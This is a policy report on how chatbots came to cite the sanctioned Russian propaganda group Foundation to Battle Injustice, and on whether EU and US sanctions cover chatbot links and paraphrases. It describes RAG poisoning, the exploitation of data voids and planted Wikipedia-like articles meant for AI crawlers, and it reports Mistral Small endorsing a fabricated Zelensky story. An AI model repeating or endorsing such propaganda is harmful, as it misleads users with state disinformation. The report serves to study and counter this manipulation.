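# The Foundation to Battle Injustice in chatbot answers: sanctions, company responsibility and the responses to Demos's 2026 findings

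## The Foundation, the chatbots and the question of responsibility

The Foundation to Battle Injustice (the Foundation) is a Russian organisation that presents itself as a human rights charity and publishes false stories about Ukraine and Western governments. The European Union and the United States have both sanctioned it. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos reported that five large language models, the AI systems that generate a chatbot's text, had drawn on the Foundation's material in their answers. One was GPT 4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model since retired. Demos's researchers asked it about false allegations that Ukraine was turning the bodies of its dead soldiers into meat products and sending them to frontline warehouses and shops. Nilsson-Julien reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that the model cited an article by the Foundation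 as evidence. A reader who had never heard of the Foundation would have seen the allegation attributed to a human rights group.

### Who runs the Foundation and what it publishes

OpenSanctions, a database of government sanctions lists, reproduces the EU's description of the Foundation as a "fake human-rights defence NGO" that Yevgeny Prigozhin created on 23 March 2021. Prigozhin led the Wagner mercenary group and had earlier founded the Internet Research Agency, the online propaganda operation that sowed dissent during the 2016 US presidential election. He died in a plane crash in August 2023, two months after a failed mutiny against Russia's military leadership. Since then, according to *Pro-Kremlin operation weaponises investigative media to claim Ukraine uses orphans* (Jones, 2025), Oksana Vovk has managed the Foundation under the name Mira Terada. She had served a prison sentence in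 the United States for money laundering.

Who Vovk answers to is less clear. *“Pashinyan’s illness,” “looming war with Russia,” and “gas chambers on Mount Ararat”* (2026), published by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, states flatly that the Foundation now works under the control of Russia's presidential administration. The leaked papers it describes come from the Social Design Agency, a propaganda contractor to that administration. In one report from June 2025, an employee updated her superiors on a Foundation "investigation" which claimed that Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, owned a business selling Ukrainian children to paedophiles. That fits with state control, though a contractor may also track work that somebody else ordered.

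The Foundation publishes in English, German, French and Russian. *Still marching on(line)*, a study of the 2025 Moldovan election by Nazari, Buziashvili and colleagues, lists its regular themes as corruption among politicians and judges, political repression, paedophilia, and discrimination against various groups. Its politics change with the audience. One headline accuses Ukrainian soldiers of torturing women, and another introduces an interview with an American pastor about the destruction of traditional values. Nazari and colleagues conclude that the Foundation promotes no particular viewpoint and looks for whatever will wear down trust in Western institutions. When the EU sanctioned the Foundation in July 2025, the Council's statement, republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, cited a campaign accusing French soldiers of kidnapping children from Niger.

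In September 2025, Jones examined a video bearing the Foundation's logo that claimed Ukraine was using orphans, disabled people and the elderly to clear landmines. To appear credible, the video cited Bellingcat, a well-known investigative outlet, and included a screenshot of a real Bellingcat article, but that article was about staff of the Halo Trust, a mine-clearing charity. Bellingcat disowned the story. The video also claimed that Bellingcat had interviewed the director of a Ukrainian charity for older people, who said she had never given any of its journalists an interview. Euronews estimated that the video had more than 10 million views on X alone. The logo is weak evidence of authorship because impersonation is so common in disinformation, and Jones says only that the Foundation "is believed to be behind" the claims.

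### How a story leaves the Foundation's site

Much of the traffic passes through Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that has spread fabricated stories since at least August 2023, often as staged or AI-generated videos. France's SGDSN, the defence and national security secretariat whose VIGINUM unit tracks foreign interference online, analysed 77 of its operations up to March 2025 and found that they followed a fairly regular path. A throwaway account, or an influencer whom the operators probably pay, posts the story first. In at least half the cases, a foreign news site, most often in Africa or the Middle East, then runs an article repeating it. This step, which SGDSN calls laundering, hides the Russian origin and gives later accounts a newspaper to quote. Pro-Russian influencers and fake news sites amplify the story, and eventually politicians and ordinary users share it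 unprompted.

The Foundation's members and contributors relay nearly all Storm-1516 stories, often within hours, and SGDSN thinks somebody probably instructs them to. The Foundation also places some of its own "investigations" on CopyCop, a network of at least 293 sites run by John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia. Warren, Linvill and colleagues (2024) at Clemson University in South Carolina found in *Writers of the Storm* that the behaviour of Storm-1516 and the Foundation was too closely linked to be explained by accident or shared aims alone. SGDSN considers it possible that a Russian intelligence service coordinates Storm-1516, but The Insider writes that nobody knows for certain who is behind it.

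Some of the spread is much more ordinary. Lucas Leiroz, a Brazilian writer, had published 474 pieces on the site VT Foreign Policy in the two years before the Moldovan election, and Nazari and colleagues found that he consistently cites the Foundation, with a link. A reader or a search engine then finds a foreign policy column with a source. In *AI Manipulation*, Carl Miller (2026), who led the Demos study, calls the general technique "synthetic laundering", which means making one source look like many. This complicates any remedy that identifies its targets by name. A sanctions list that includes the Foundation clearly covers the Foundation's own site, but it is much less clear how it applies to a column that cites the Foundation.

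### How a chatbot comes to cite it

A chatbot can answer from what its model learned in training, or it can search first. Engineers call the second method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Products differ in the details, but the order is roughly this:

1. The user asks a question, and the system turns it into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine retrieves pages that seem to match.
3. The system selects some of those pages, or passages from them, and hands them to the model along with the question.
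4. The model writes an answer, using both the passages and what it learned in training.
5. The system shows links to pages as citations.

When a user's question contains an unusual phrase from a false story, the search will tend to find pages that repeat the phrase. The ranking of results also matters, and outsiders can influence it. *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), traces two sites in a Storm-1516 cluster to lapsed Armenian domains, one of which had belonged to a travel company. Search engines tend to treat a domain with a history as more reliable, and the lab suggests that the operators wanted the domains for this reason.

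None of these five steps checks who published a page. A developer can add such a check, most simply with an exclusion list of sites that the search may not use. A citation shows only that the system connected a page with the answer, and the page may not support the sentence beside it.

Training offers no such convenient point to intervene. It adjusts a model's billions of numerical weights to fit an enormous body of text, and the finished model contains no separate documents that anyone could delete. The model may still reproduce parts of that text. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with training data up to December 2023, the opening of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American "biolabs" in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, had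 saved that article at least 17 times. But a text's presence on the web evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will memorise it. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, and the same method recovered none of their text from the model.

DFRLab concludes that a developer can deal with a bad source in retrieval by blocking its domain, but that removing propaganda from a model's weights requires a full retrain. The claim about retraining seems a little strong, since further training can teach a model to reject a claim it once absorbed. But the contrast is sound, and it matters for deciding what a company can reasonably do. DFRLab did not look for the Foundation's articles in training data. An answer that repeats one of the Foundation's stories does not show whether the story came from retrieval or training, and flyingpenguin's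 *Haversack of RAG* faults Demos for not checking.

### Data voids and deliberate manipulation

Chatbots do best on subjects that many reliable outlets have covered. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and sells AI developers a product to counter them. All the leading chatbots except DeepSeek, which gave the Chinese government's position, correctly identified the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha as a Russian atrocity. But when asked about a Cypriot casino or a superyacht that President Volodymyr Zelensky had supposedly bought with stolen aid, several chatbots repeated the story as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites.

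The difference is what Microsoft researchers call a data void, a subject on which the available information "is limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". No newspaper had reported that Zelensky bought a casino before the lie appeared, because he had not bought one. A search on the subject therefore finds the lie and possibly a later debunking.

A void can also occur early in a story's life, when few corrections may exist yet. On 20 October 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Within two weeks, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated falsehoods from it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026).

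Propagandists can prompt people to look for information as well as supply it. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, present a new paper by Clemson researchers who followed Storm-1516's stories about Zelensky from social media into Google searches. On this account, Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about, and rarely what they believe. If that is right, a story can convince no one and still send curious people to a search engine or chatbot, where they encounter the data void.

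Businesses also want chatbots to find their pages. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the commercial practice of making content more likely to appear in AI answers, as search engine optimisation does for search results. Its practitioners write new material for models to find and edit existing material on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Miller counts more than 50 companies in the field. Demos calls the hostile use of similar methods RAG poisoning. Its report, *GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine, 2026), defines this as the deliberate manipulation of online information so that AI models amplify false or misleading narratives. The techniques overlap, and RAG poisoning differs from GEO mostly in purpose and truthfulness. Miller told Euronews that Demos was not accusing GEO companies of working for states.

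At least one Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, has aimed to influence chatbots. Leaked papers reported by The Insider describe the agency's project for an imitation of Wikipedia, with some articles edited to carry its version of events. One aim was to attract the crawlers that gather text for AI models. The German version had a performance target of "training six AI platforms on edited articles", at 500 a month. The Insider warns that the figures may be inflated, and contractors have good reason to impress a paying client. The papers are good evidence of the agency's intent, but they do not establish that the Foundation shares it. The Foundation's stories could reach a chatbot simply because hardly anyone else writes about the things it invents.

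### Four ways to use a sanctioned source

Suppose a user asks whether cryptocurrency mining by Zelensky is the reason for Ukraine's power cuts. This is another of the Foundation's stories, and Demos included it in the test. A chatbot whose search turns up the Foundation's article could do any of the following:

- Endorse the story. Mistral Small 3.2, a French model, did this when Demos asked: it supported the claim and cited the Foundation's supposed months-long investigation.
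- Repeat the story without saying where it comes from, so that it reads like common knowledge.
- Cite the article with a warning that its publisher is a Russian influence organisation under sanctions.
- Rebut the story, with or without a link to the article. About half of the answers in Demos's tests rejected or debunked the false claims in some way.

A chatbot may name the Foundation without adding a warning. Because the name sounds like a charity's, most readers will learn no more about the story's origin than if the chatbot had left it out. Even a good rebuttal may link to the Foundation's site.

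Sanctions law was not written with any of this in mind. An asset freeze blocks a listed party's property and forbids people and companies to give it money or other economic resources. The EU imposed one on the Foundation on 15 July 2025, under the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/2642* (2024). A broadcasting ban, a separate EU measure, forbids operators to transmit a named outlet's content or help others do so. Neither measure clearly covers a chatbot's answer, which pays the Foundation nothing and which few people would call a broadcast. But the answer does give the Foundation an audience, and Nazari and colleagues report that the European Commission counts distributing a listed body's content on social media as providing an economic resource. Which of the four acts, if any, does the law forbid, and who should prevent the harmful ones it allows?

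## 2022 to 2025: what EU sanctions forbid

In July 2025 the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, imposed an asset freeze on the Foundation but not a broadcasting ban. Such bans still matter because the EU designed them for propaganda, and the European Commission had already applied them to search engines when those were the closest thing to a chatbot.

### The ban on RT and Sputnik

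On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council of the EU added Article 2f to Regulation 833/2014, which contains many of its economic sanctions against Russia. The article forbids operators to broadcast any content by the outlets listed in Annex XV, or to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to broadcast" it. It mentions cable, satellite, internet providers, video-sharing platforms and apps, but only as examples. A second paragraph suspends the outlets' broadcasting licences and distribution contracts. The first outlets listed were RT and Sputnik, both Russian state outlets, and the list has grown since. The Council added eight more in February 2025 alone, according to *EU restrictive measures in response to situation in Ukraine*, a page by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán.

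Article 2f does not mention search engines, but that March the European Commission wrote to Google to explain why it thought the ban covered them. It used an argument from *Google Spain*, the 2014 case that let people demand the removal of some search results about themselves. The argument was that many users would never find a page if a search engine did not show it. The Commission reasoned that a search engine that kept listing RT and Sputnik would therefore facilitate access to their content. It concluded that search providers had to remove every link to the two outlets' sites from results shown to users in the EU, along with any of their content, including the short descriptions under the links.

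The letter became public because Google uploaded it to a database of government requests, according to Engadget's *EU tells Google to delist Russian state media websites from search*. *EU Sanctions takes rt.com out of Google search results*, by the search-visibility company SISTRIX, shows rt.com disappearing from Google's German results between 12 and 13 March. This is the closest precedent for chatbots, but a weak one, since it consists of the Commission's opinion and one company's decision to follow it.

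The European Commission has since taken much the same view in its standing guidance, *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which defines "broadcast" as distributing any type of content to an audience by any means, including short video extracts and news items. Caching services, search engines, social networks and hosting companies must all comply. The ban also applies to new domains that the outlet controls or uses to get around it, so blocking the outlet's main address is not enough. The Commission makes an exception for journalists acting in good faith, who may use extracts to show their audience objectively what a banned outlet is publishing.

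### What the courts have decided

A week after the ban began, RT France, a television channel based just outside Paris, asked the EU's General Court to annul it. According to the court's *Judgment of the General Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), the Russian state budget provides almost all of the funding for the channel's parent organisation. RT France argued, among other things, that the ban violated its freedom of expression and its freedom to conduct a business. Fifteen judges heard the case under an expedited procedure and dismissed it on 27 July 2022.

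EU law permits limits on free expression only if they have a legal basis, leave the essence of the right intact and are proportionate to a legitimate aim. The Council said it aimed to protect public order and security from a propaganda campaign that supported the invasion and was run through outlets under the permanent control of Russia's leadership. It also promised to keep the ban only until the aggression and the propaganda stopped. *Defending Democracy*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the court also reasoned that the sanctions left the outlets free to do things other than broadcast in the EU. The recitals to the ban give research and interviews as examples.

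So *RT France v Council* supports a temporary ban on broadcasting by outlets that a hostile state controls. It gives much less support to a rule against repeating a claim RT once made, because such a rule would restrict speakers with no connection to the Russian state, and no such speaker was before the court. The court also did not decide whether search engines had to delist anything.

The meaning of "operator" took longer to settle. The European Commission (2023) told companies that the ban covered anyone "exercising a commercial or professional activity" who broadcast the content or helped to do so. German prosecutors then accused three people of posting RT Germany's videos on a blog four times in 2023, an offence that carries between three months and five years in prison. The blog was free to read, though its readers had donated about €60,000 to two of the accused. Defence lawyers argued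 that people who were not running a business could not be operators.

The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed in *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026), published on 2 July. It held that an operator is anybody "directly or indirectly responsible for making available or transmitting that content to the public", paid or unpaid, regardless of the amount of material or the length of time. The court reasoned that an exemption for unpaid sites would let them spread the propaganda freely and defeat the purpose of the ban. It also said that the Commission's guidance is not binding and had wrongly narrowed the law.

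AI companies are commercial by any definition, so the part about donations hardly affects them. The rest of the judgment could count for or against them. "Indirectly responsible for making available" describes a chatbot's developer rather well. But if the Commission's guidance is only guidance, so is its view that search engines must delist, and a developer could contest that view in court.

### The Foundation's place on the list

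Article 2f is part of the sanctions over the war itself. In October 2024 the Council set up a separate regime, Regulation 2024/2642, against what it calls Russia's destabilising activities, which include sabotage, election interference and information manipulation. This regime now covers the Foundation. At first, listed organisations faced only an asset freeze, while listed individuals also faced a travel ban.

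The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/963* (2025), adopted on 20 May, added a media ban. The ban's wording follows Article 2f almost exactly, but it also prohibits advertising in a banned outlet's content. A decision of this kind commits the member states, and a regulation must then follow to bind companies directly. Jourová (2022), then a vice-president of the Commission, described the same sequence for the RT ban in *Parliamentary question* and noted that the member states had to agree unanimously. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Council Regulation (EU) 2024/2642* (2025) made the media ban binding on companies by adding it to the 2024 regulation as Article 1c.

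The new ban applies only to outlets that the Council lists in an annex, and the Council published the May decision with that annex blank. Global Trade Alert's *EU* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, records the ban as a framework with no implementation date.

The EU listed the Foundation eight weeks later, on 15 July 2025. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1443* (2025) lists it as number 14 among the legal persons, entities and bodies in Annex I, the asset-freeze list. The decision did not change the media annex. A parallel regulation added the same nine people and six organisations to the asset-freeze list that binds companies, as Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board notes in *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1444* (2025).

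The Council identifies the Foundation by its date of creation and a single website, fondfbr.ru. As reasons for the listing, it cites the Niger story and says the Foundation has amplified many Storm-1516 operations since Prigozhin's death. On that basis, the Council holds the Foundation responsible for using coordinated information manipulation to carry out and support Russian government policies that threaten democracy and security. On the same day, it listed closely related organisations, including the BRICS Journalist Association, which it links to the Foundation and accuses of passing off Storm-1516 fakes as independent journalism. It also listed Tigerweb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea that runs the network of pro-Russian news portals known as Portal Kombat or Pravda.

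The Council did not explain why it left the Foundation out of the media annex. It may have done so because it justified the media ban by pointing to outlets under the permanent control of the Russian leadership, whereas its reasons for listing the Foundation describe support for Russian policy and do not allege control. This explanation would no longer hold if the Council could substantiate The Insider's claim that the presidential administration runs the Foundation. It is also speculative, and the Council may simply have preferred a familiar tool. EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats*, a later notice from the EU's diplomatic service, announces two more listings for information manipulation, again by asset freeze.

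The freeze is still in force. On 8 October 2026 ministers extended the whole regime to 9 October 2027, as the Council of the EU announced in *Russia’s hybrid activities* (2026). At the time of the extension, the regime covered 80 individuals and 20 entities, according to *EU extends sanctions for Russia-linked hybrid threats to 2027* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

### What an asset freeze forbids

Article 2 of the 2024 regulation freezes all "funds" and "economic resources" that the Foundation owns, holds or controls. It also forbids anyone to make either available, "directly or indirectly", to the Foundation or for its benefit.

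The Council of the EU defines funds as financial assets and benefits of every kind, including cash, deposits, shares, interest and credit. Economic resources include any other asset, tangible or intangible, that someone could use to obtain funds, goods or services, such as a delivery van or a trademark. Freezing an economic resource means preventing its use to obtain funds, goods or services, for instance by selling it or renting it out. National authorities can authorise exceptions, mostly for basic needs, legal fees and certain telecommunications services.

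A company is not liable if it "did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect" that its actions would break the rules. After Demos published its findings in July 2026, a developer whose model had cited the Foundation could hardly claim that it didn't expect this to happen again. It might still argue that it had no reason to think a citation was *unlawful*. No court has tested that argument under this regulation, and judges rarely look favourably on companies that plead confusion about the law.

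The regulation separately forbids knowingly and intentionally taking part in activities that circumvent the sanctions. The Council lowered this threshold, so a person who realises that an activity may have the effect of circumventing the sanctions, and accepts that possibility, is also in breach.

The rules apply to everyone within EU territory, to EU citizens and EU-incorporated companies anywhere in the world, and to any other company for business it does at least partly in the EU. Mistral, a French company, must therefore obey them everywhere, while OpenAI and Google must obey them when they serve European users. Much of the rest of OpenAI's and Google's business is subject instead to US sanctions, which contain a broad exemption for information.

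Member states enforce the sanctions. Each designates its own authorities and sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The Commission advises people who see a possible violation to report it to their national authority or through its anonymous whistleblower tool. Broadcasting bans mostly involve different officials. RUSI describes national audiovisual regulators monitoring websites and social media as well as television. *Holding the line*, by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, adds that governments are supposed to make internet providers block the banned sites. Two countries could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot answer, at least until one of their courts referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

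### Paying the Foundation or selling it an account

Some dealings with the Foundation raise no difficult question about speech. The regulation clearly forbids giving funds to a listed body, so a developer could not pay the Foundation for its articles, whether to train a model on them or to display them. The prohibition also covers indirect payments, such as those passed on by an intermediary. Sharing advertising revenue with the sites a chatbot cites would break the same rule if the Foundation received a share.

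Selling the Foundation a chatbot account is also forbidden, because the Foundation would pay with frozen funds, and a freeze bars any transfer or use of them. Providing the service may itself be forbidden too. In its guidance on Regulation 269/2014, an older asset-freeze regulation with the same definition of economic resources, the Commission says that nobody may provide a listed body with internet services, hosting or other means that it could use to obtain funds. An account that drafts and translates articles for publication seems similar enough to be covered. Only this second reason applies to a free account, so it is a little less certain that providing one is forbidden.

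Both conclusions assume that EU law applies. If an American company in the United States sold an account to an office in Moscow, and no part of the deal took place in the EU, Regulation 2024/2642 would not cover the sale, though US sanctions might.

### Links, paraphrases and copies

The other three cases are harder to judge. No court or sanctions authority appears to have ruled on a chatbot's answer under any of these rules, so every conclusion in the table is an inference from the legal texts and the Commission's statements about other services. The middle column applies to the Foundation today, and the right-hand column to an outlet such as RT.

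| What the chatbot does | Source under an asset freeze only | Source under a broadcasting ban |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the source's own site | Unsettled, probably allowed | Probably forbidden |
| Paraphrases the source without a link | Very probably allowed | Unsettled |
| Cites a third site's copy | Unsettled, probably allowed unless the source controls that site | Probably forbidden if the copy is a straight one |

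A link can bring the Foundation readers, but it is unclear whether readers count as an economic resource. Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) reports an analysis that found AI chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites, including RT's and Sputnik's, in the last quarter of 2025. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the Foundation.

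The Commission thinks an audience can be an economic resource. Its guidance on the older regulation treats content as something that can carry advertising. It adds that showing the public a listed person's music or videos, even for free, creates visibility, which can lead to advertising income or ticket sales. This "can amount to" supplying an economic resource. *European Union*, by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, takes this to mean that search engines are not allowed to make a frozen entity's content available to EU audiences. That goes somewhat further than the Commission's wording, which is about video platforms and music streaming.

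On the Commission's theory, much depends on what the Foundation gains from a visit to its site. If the site earned money from advertising or donations, a link could contribute to that income. But if the Russian state covers all the Foundation's costs regardless of readership, an audience may be what the Foundation wants without being an asset it can exchange for anything.

The theory also fits poorly with the rest of the law. In May 2025 the Council separately banned distributing the content of listed outlets. If an asset freeze already did that, most of the new ban would be redundant for any outlet whose assets the Council had frozen. The freeze is more naturally read as a rule about money and property, and the media ban as a rule about content. The Commission could reply that the two overlap on purpose, and that the media ban applies without the authorities having to show any economic benefit.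 It could also cite the blog case, in which the Court of Justice was unsympathetic to a reading that left a gap for propaganda. On balance, linking to the Foundation is probably, but not clearly, lawful under the freeze.

For RT, however, the 2022 letter suggests that the ban covers chatbot links. In it, the Commission told search engines to remove links to RT, and a chatbot that searches the web and displays links does the same job. A developer whose chatbot kept citing rt.com to European users would have to persuade a court either that the Commission was wrong about search engines or that chatbots are different.

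When a chatbot paraphrases the Foundation's story without a link or a name, the Foundation gets neither publicity nor anything it could sell, so the asset freeze probably doesn't apply. Even if the story itself counted as a frozen asset, freezing means stopping an asset from being used to obtain funds, goods or services, and an uncredited paraphrase obtains none of those for anyone on the sanctions list. The freeze is therefore least able to reach the answers that do most to hide where a story came from.

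It is unclear whether a paraphrase still counts as content "by" the banned outlet under a broadcasting ban. The Commission's letter covered short descriptions in search results, but those are usually copied from the page itself. The ban would plausibly cover a full summary that substitutes for the article. The Insider reports that Reporters Without Borders got several chatbots to produce comprehensive summaries of articles from sanctioned outlets in tests in June and August 2026. The ban can hardly cover a single false claim that thousands of people have repeated since RT first published it, but there is no obvious place to draw the line between such a claim and a full summary.

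Sanctioned material often reaches readers through sites that are not on any sanctions list. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes this happening on a large scale. If a chatbot cites a site that has copied one of the Foundation's articles, the visit and any advertising revenue go to that site. The freeze would then apply only if the Foundation owned or controlled the site, or if some benefit reached the Foundation. Lucas Leiroz's columns on VT Foreign Policy, which link to the Foundation, are even further removed because they are his own writing rather than copies.

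The rules are much stricter for a banned outlet. The accused in the German blog case were third parties who had reposted RT's videos, and the Court of Justice held that someone who does this can be an operator. If the repost is an unlawful broadcast, a service that directs people to it is arguably facilitating that broadcast. Science Feedback argues that platforms breach the sanctions when they host republished RT material, even if someone has cut it or added a watermark.

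A developer can filter out rt.com by name, but a copy on an unfamiliar domain is much harder to catch. In a study of four chatbots, ISD found that some had trouble recognising Russian state-affiliated content when other sites had distributed it. For an outlet banned under the 2024 regulation, the defence of having no reasonable cause to suspect would probably matter most when the content comes from such copies.

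### Search engine or broadcaster?

Several of these verdicts depend on how a chatbot is classified. Chatbots that use retrieval are very similar to search engines. They run a search and show people links to pages they would probably not have found on their own, which is what the Commission objected to in Google's case. If anything, a chatbot has more influence over what people read, because it picks a few pages and tells them what those pages contain instead of leaving them to choose among many links. It would be strange if rewriting the description under a link exempted a developer from the delisting duty.

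Someone could go further and call the developer a broadcaster, because it decides how the system searches and which sites to exclude, and the answer appears under its own brand. When Mistral's model endorsed the story about Zelensky's cryptocurrency mining, the endorsement was the model's own text, so Mistral could not easily argue, as a search engine's operator can, that it only points to other people's words.

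The case against both comparisons is that the ban covers content by the listed outlet, while a chatbot's answer is mostly new text and may well contradict the source. If every answer that drew on RT counted as a broadcast of RT, a rebuttal that quoted one sentence would also be illegal, unless the concession for journalists extended to software. The Commission wrote that concession with the media in mind. People must also be able to tell in advance what is a crime, and it is a stretch to expect them to read "broadcast" as including paraphrase when the offence can bring five years in prison.

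Developers might also say that an answer does not reach "the public" because it goes to one user. This argument is weak because a page of search results also goes to one user, and anybody can open a chatbot and ask the same question.

The search engine comparison seems right for links and for text copied from a banned outlet, but much less convincing for paraphrase. Calling the developer a broadcaster adds little, because Article 2f treats those who facilitate a broadcast in the same way as those who make one. Whether the outlet's own content reaches the user matters more. No court has endorsed this view, but under it the ban could apply even to a chatbot that never searches. That might include cases like the RT article that DFRLab got a Meta model to complete from memory, where the developer has no link to remove.

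The comparison will matter for the Foundation only if the Council adds the Foundation to the media annex. This would require the member states' unanimous agreement but no new kind of sanction, because the framework already exists. A link to fondfbr.ru would then have the same legal status as a link to rt.com.

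## US sanctions and the exemption for information

The United States has probably never put the Foundation on a sanctions list, although Nilsson-Julien reported that it had. Her article gives no date, order or programme for a US listing. The main US list is the Specially Designated Nationals list, run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Base's *Foundation to Battle Injustice*, a record from a sanctions-screening service, shows no match for the Foundation in April 2026 on that list or on the US government's consolidated list for screening customers. It does show the Foundation on two EU lists and one list each from France, Belgium and Monaco.

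The US government translates the Foundation's name differently, so a name search can miss an entry. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Targets the Kremlin's Continued Malign Political Influence Operations in the U.S* (2022) mentions Prigozhin's "Foundation for Battling Injustice (FBR)". The initials match the web address in the EU's entry, fondfbr.ru, so this is almost certainly the same organisation. According to the press release, Aleksandr Ionov, a Russian who worked with the FSB security service, sought to collaborate with the Foundation in 2021 on whether they could directly support a candidate for governor of a US state. On the day of the release, the Treasury listed Ionov, one other person and four organisations, but not the Foundation. It could have listed the Foundation later under the other name, but Base draws on OpenSanctions, which also tracks the US lists and would probably have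 connected the two names.

Euronews may have confused the Foundation with a different Russian body, listed in OFAC's *THE FOUNDATION FOR NATIONAL VALUES PROTECTION*. That body is linked to Prigozhin and to Alexander Malkevich, whose own listing appears in the Federal Register (2021). Or the article may have meant that the Foundation's founder, Prigozhin, was under US sanctions, which he was. In May 2026, almost three years after his death, OFAC's *PRIGOZHIN, Yevgeniy Viktorovich* still listed him under four programmes, based on executive orders 13661 (Ukraine), 13694 (cyberattacks), 13848 (election interference) and 14024 (Russia's harmful activities abroad). He may have been removed since. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*, from July 2026, announces the removal of 84 people and organisations, some of them dead,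 without naming them in the text.

### Does Prigozhin's listing cover the Foundation?

Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, US sanctions block an organisation if blocked persons together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly, even if it is not on a sanctions list itself. Two blocked shareholders with 25 percent each are enough. The rule covers only ownership, whereas the EU also freezes assets that a listed party controls but does not own.

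OFAC's 50 percent rule probably does not cover the Foundation, because the rule depends on ownership rather than control. Under Russia's Civil Code, a charitable foundation has no members or shareholders, and it owns whatever its founder gives it. If the Foundation has that legal form, as its name suggests, Prigozhin could have run it for years without owning any of it in OFAC's sense. He is also dead, and the rule depends on who owns an organisation now. The Insider's claim that the presidential administration runs the Foundation is about control, so it would not bring the Foundation under the rule either. A cautious bank might still refuse the Foundation's money.

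As long as the Foundation remains unlisted and outside the 50 percent rule, US asset-blocking sanctions do not restrict a developer's dealings with it. The Treasury could still list it. In 2022 the Treasury listed STOP-Imperialism, a website in English and Russian that calls itself a "global information agency", because the site acted for Ionov. The rest of the analysis therefore considers what would change if the Treasury listed the Foundation.

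### What a US listing does

A listing, which US officials call a designation, blocks all of the listed party's property that is in the United States or held by a US person. US persons include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the country. Anyone who holds blocked property must report it to OFAC.

US persons must also stop dealing with the listed party unless OFAC grants a licence or an exemption applies. The U.S. Treasury says the prohibitions include the provision of "funds, goods, or services by, to, or for the benefit of any blocked ...". Because the US rule explicitly mentions services, it is clearer than the EU's, which leaves room for argument about whether a service is an economic resource. The US prohibitions also cover digital services. In August 2026, OFAC's *Counter Terrorism Designations; Issuance of Counter Terrorism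 General License* (2026) allowed people to wind down their transactions with Autistici Inventati, an Italian collective that provides email and web hosting.

The US rule is also harsher on mistakes. The EU regulation protects a company that had no reasonable cause to suspect a breach, but OFAC can impose a civil penalty on a company that did not know it was dealing with a blocked party. The maximum is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison. When setting a penalty, OFAC considers what the company knew, and its largest penalties tend to involve deliberate conduct. OFAC imposed a penalty of almost $216 million on GVA Capital, a San Francisco investment firm, for managing money for a Russian oligarch it knew to be under sanctions and for failing to comply with a subpoena.

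### What the exemption protects

All four orders against Prigozhin rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property and ban transactions after declaring a national emergency. Congress limited that power in 1988, after customs officers seized books and magazines from embargoed countries. The limit, now at 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), is known as the Berman Amendment after Howard Berman, the California congressman who proposed it.

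Under the amendment, the president may not "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of information or informational materials, whether or not the exchange is commercial. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and news wire feeds. OFAC at first read the exemption narrowly, so Congress broadened it in 1994 to cover information "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The exemption excludes some export-controlled material and espionage, but not propaganda. Because the amendment limits the president's authority under the act, an executive order issued under that act cannot override it.

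Courts have given weight to the word "indirectly". In 2020, President Trump tried to use the same act to stop American companies from doing business with TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions before trial, in *Marland v. Trump* and *TikTok v. Trump*. They reasoned that banning the services behind the app would probably amount to an indirect ban on its videos.

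OFAC's regulations typically exempt only material that is "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. They do not exempt commissioning new work, substantially altering work, or providing marketing and business consulting. If OFAC listed the Foundation, its articles might be exempt, but an American generative engine optimisation (GEO) company could not take it on as a client and make them more visible to chatbots, because that work would be marketing.

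OFAC drew this line itself, and it does not appear in the statute. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld it against a chemical engineer who had supplied software to Iran, partly by deferring to OFAC's interpretation. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so a company could challenge the line again. It would have a decent textual argument, because the statute protects news wire feeds, whose subscribers pay for stories that have not been written yet. But without some such line, a listed body could buy almost any creative service from an American company, which Congress probably did not intend.

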